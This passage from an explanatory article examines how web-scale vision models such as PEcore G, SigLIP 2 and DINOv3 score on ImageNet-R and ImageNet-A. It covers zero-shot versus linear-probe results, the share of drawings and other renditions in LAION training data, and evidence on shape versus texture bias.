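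The drop from photographs to renditions may also have disappeared. Multiplying PEcore G's odds of a correct answer on ImageNet by 3.7, as in the estimates for CLIP, gives an accuracy of about 96% on photographs of ImageNet-R's classes, the same as its score on the renditions. This estimate is rough because many of the model's remaining errors on ImageNet may be due to wrong or ambiguous labels.

ImageNet-A still separates the models somewhat. In the zero-shot comparison in *TuringViT*, four of the five models score between 95.0% and 95.7% on ImageNet-R, but between 84.3% and 89.7% on ImageNet-A. However, the top ImageNet-A scores have little room to rise. PEcore G already scores above the roughly 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for their graduate students, and Li and colleagues found that 1.7% of the ImageNet-A images are faulty.

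ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R remain useful for smaller models, and can rank two models in opposite orders. SigLIP 2 B and PEcore B have almost the same zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (78.2% and 78.4%), but SigLIP 2 B is more accurate on ImageNet-R (91.7% against 88.7%) and PEcore B is more accurate on ImageNet-A (62.4% against 55.0%).

### What raises the score on ImageNet-A

*TuringViT* includes an experiment with a smaller model trained on 25 million captioned images. Letting the size and proportions of the training images vary, instead of using a fixed format, raised ImageNet-A accuracy from 57.2% to 75.0%. The paper credits the variety of resolutions with making the model more robust to unusual object sizes and appearances. That would fit the earlier evidence that small objects make ImageNet-A difficult, but accuracy also rose from 64.8% to 77.3% on ordinary ImageNet and from 78.3% to 90.8%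 on ImageNet-R. The change removed a larger share of the errors on ImageNet-R (58%) than on ImageNet-A (42%).

Training on video improves results more on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-R. After a short final stage of training that included captioned videos, the smaller of the two finished TuringViT models rose from 84.4% to 87.9% on ImageNet-A, but only from 94.6% to 95.0% on ImageNet-R. PEcore G gained 1.4 points on ImageNet-A and 0.4 on ImageNet-R after a similar stage. Both models also eliminated a larger share of their errors on ImageNet-A. *TuringViT* suggests that videos help because they show the same object from changing viewpoints and in changing surroundings.

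### Zero-shot scores against linear probes

The table lists PEcore G twice, once with zero-shot classification and once with a linear probe, both using the same frozen image encoder and input size. The linear probe is 3.9 points more accurate on ImageNet, but 3.6 points less accurate on ImageNet-A and 4.3 points less accurate on ImageNet-R. EVA-CLIP, a caption-trained model with about 18 billion parameters, reaches 95.7% on ImageNet-R zero-shot and 85.2% with a linear probe, though its two results use different input sizes.

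A likely reason for the gap is that the probe learns only from ImageNet photographs, so it can rely on any feature that helps there, including fine surface detail that drawings lack. A zero-shot classifier gets its classes from texts, and the texts that Bolya and colleagues used mention drawings. The label space could also explain part of the gap, if the probes chose among 1,000 classes and the zero-shot models among 200.

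DINOv3's 91.1% on ImageNet-R should therefore be compared with PEcore G's probe score of 92.2%, not its zero-shot score of 96.5%. By that comparison, DINOv3, which was trained without captions, comes within about a point of the best caption-trained models. It also beats SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-A, so a model can score high on both tests without captions. Size alone isn't enough, because Web-DINO, which also has 7 billion parameters and was trained without captions, reaches only 71.6% on ImageNet-A and 75.6% on ImageNet-R.

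### Renditions in the training data

A web-scale model could do well on ImageNet-R because it transfers what it learned from photographs, or because it trained on drawings, toys and tattoos. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first considered whether the training data contains the test images or very similar ones. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images that other researchers have used to train open versions of CLIP.

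LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified about 35% of the drawings with no similar image in its training data, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

To find out how much such pictures matter, the researchers made LAION no more similar to each test than ImageNet is:

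1. They measured the similarity of two pictures by comparing the lists of numbers that a CLIP image encoder produces for them.
2. For every test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set.
3. They deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the test picture than that.
4. They trained a new CLIP model on what was left.

Accuracy fell only slightly, and they concluded that close matches between training and test pictures can't explain CLIP's performance.

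However, this procedure deletes a drawing only if it closely resembles a particular test picture. A drawing of another dragonfly in another pose stays in the collection, and a model can still learn from it what drawn dragonflies look like. In their 2024 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their rendition classifiers on a version of LAION pruned in this way for six tests at once and found that at least 6.4% of it, more than 11 million pictures, still consisted of renditions. They estimated the share at 7.9% to 13.9% in LAION without duplicates and 0.4% to 1.2% in ImageNet, depending on how strict the classifiers are.

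They then built a training set of 57 million LAION images that their classifiers identified as photographs, and trained a small CLIP model on it from scratch. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on other training sets of the same size. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy on five test sets of photographs, including ImageNet-A, and seven test sets of renditions, including ImageNet-R.

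| Training images (57 million) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

The model trained without renditions reached 54% of the rendition accuracy of the model trained on the random sample. After the researchers removed photographs and unclear cases from the rendition tests, this figure fell to 45%. Accuracy on photographs hardly changed, so the model was not worse in general. The top two rows give the cleanest comparison, because the random sample also contains many images that the classifiers could not categorize.

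Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that a CLIP model trained only on photographs generalises to renditions about as poorly as ImageNet-trained networks do. But when the researchers added renditions to the training photographs, models with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to recognise art with the same accuracy.

These models are small by current standards. PEcore G trained on 5.4 billion captioned images, almost a hundred times as many as the largest experiment used, and a model might transfer better from photographs to art at that scale. There was no sign of this in the experiments, where the relative loss stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images. If renditions are as common in PEcore G's training data as in LAION, it trained on more than 400 million of them, while ImageNet has about 15,000. For such a model, ImageNet-R mostly tests recognition of familiar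 kinds of pictures, which largely answers the question that Hendrycks and colleagues left open about Instagram.

*TuringViT* applies the same reasoning to its own results. Its larger model trails a version of SigLIP 2 by 0.4 points on ImageNet-R and 1.9 on ImageNet-Sketch, and the paper suggests that the model's 850 million training pairs contain too few renditions and sketches. XPeng's filter discards images with little texture, which could well include line drawings and cartoons, but filtering the data raised accuracy on both tests in a smaller experiment. The comparison of data sizes is also incomplete, because TuringViT first learned to reproduce the features of another web-trained model, and the 850 million pairs do not include that model's training images.

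### Shape and texture in web-scale models

The classification tables in these three papers include neither Cue Conflict nor Silhouette, so evidence on which cues such models use comes from other work. Kim and colleagues tested three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion LAION pairs, and three DINOv2 models. They used linear probes trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and checked whether each model's preference differed from 0.5, where shape and texture count equally.

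On Cue Conflict, only one of the three OpenCLIP models showed a statistically significant preference for shape ($p$ = 0.037, compared with 0.276 and 0.565 for the other two). On the researchers' own images, which show either contours or texture but never both, all three preferred shape ($p$ ≤ 0.002). The DINOv2 models preferred shape on both tests.

Kim and colleagues consider the OpenCLIP result a failure of Cue Conflict. They expected a preference for shape because matching pictures to captions should favour coarse meaning over surface detail. But Cue Conflict is meant to measure whether these models prefer shape, so that expectation can't show which test is right. The tests' results are also compatible, because a model can be better at recognising contours alone than textures alone and still follow neither consistently when they conflict.

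The $p$-values indicate how clearly a preference differs from 0.5, not how large it is. Even a model with no preference would have a shape bias of 50%, which is higher than the ordinary ResNet-50's 22% or so but still far below the 96% of people.

OpenCLIP may do well on the contour images partly because it was trained on more line art, rather than because it relies more on shape in photographs. The contour images show white lines on black, and around a tenth of the training data is renditions, which probably include many similar drawings.

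*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* avoids line drawings by weakening one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. It tests several models, including a CLIP vision transformer, over the 16 categories. Those trained with both images and language came closest to people in how much accuracy they lost when each cue was weakened. This is better evidence that they use cues more as people do, but training on art could contribute here too, because a photograph with smoothed surfaces looks somewhat like a painting.

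The same problem is worse for Silhouette. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained on more data came closer to people on silhouettes, but the web is full of logos, icons and clip art made of solid black shapes, so the models may have seen similar images in training. An experiment like the one with LAION's photographs could test this explanation by training one model with such pictures and one without, then comparing them on the 160 silhouettes.
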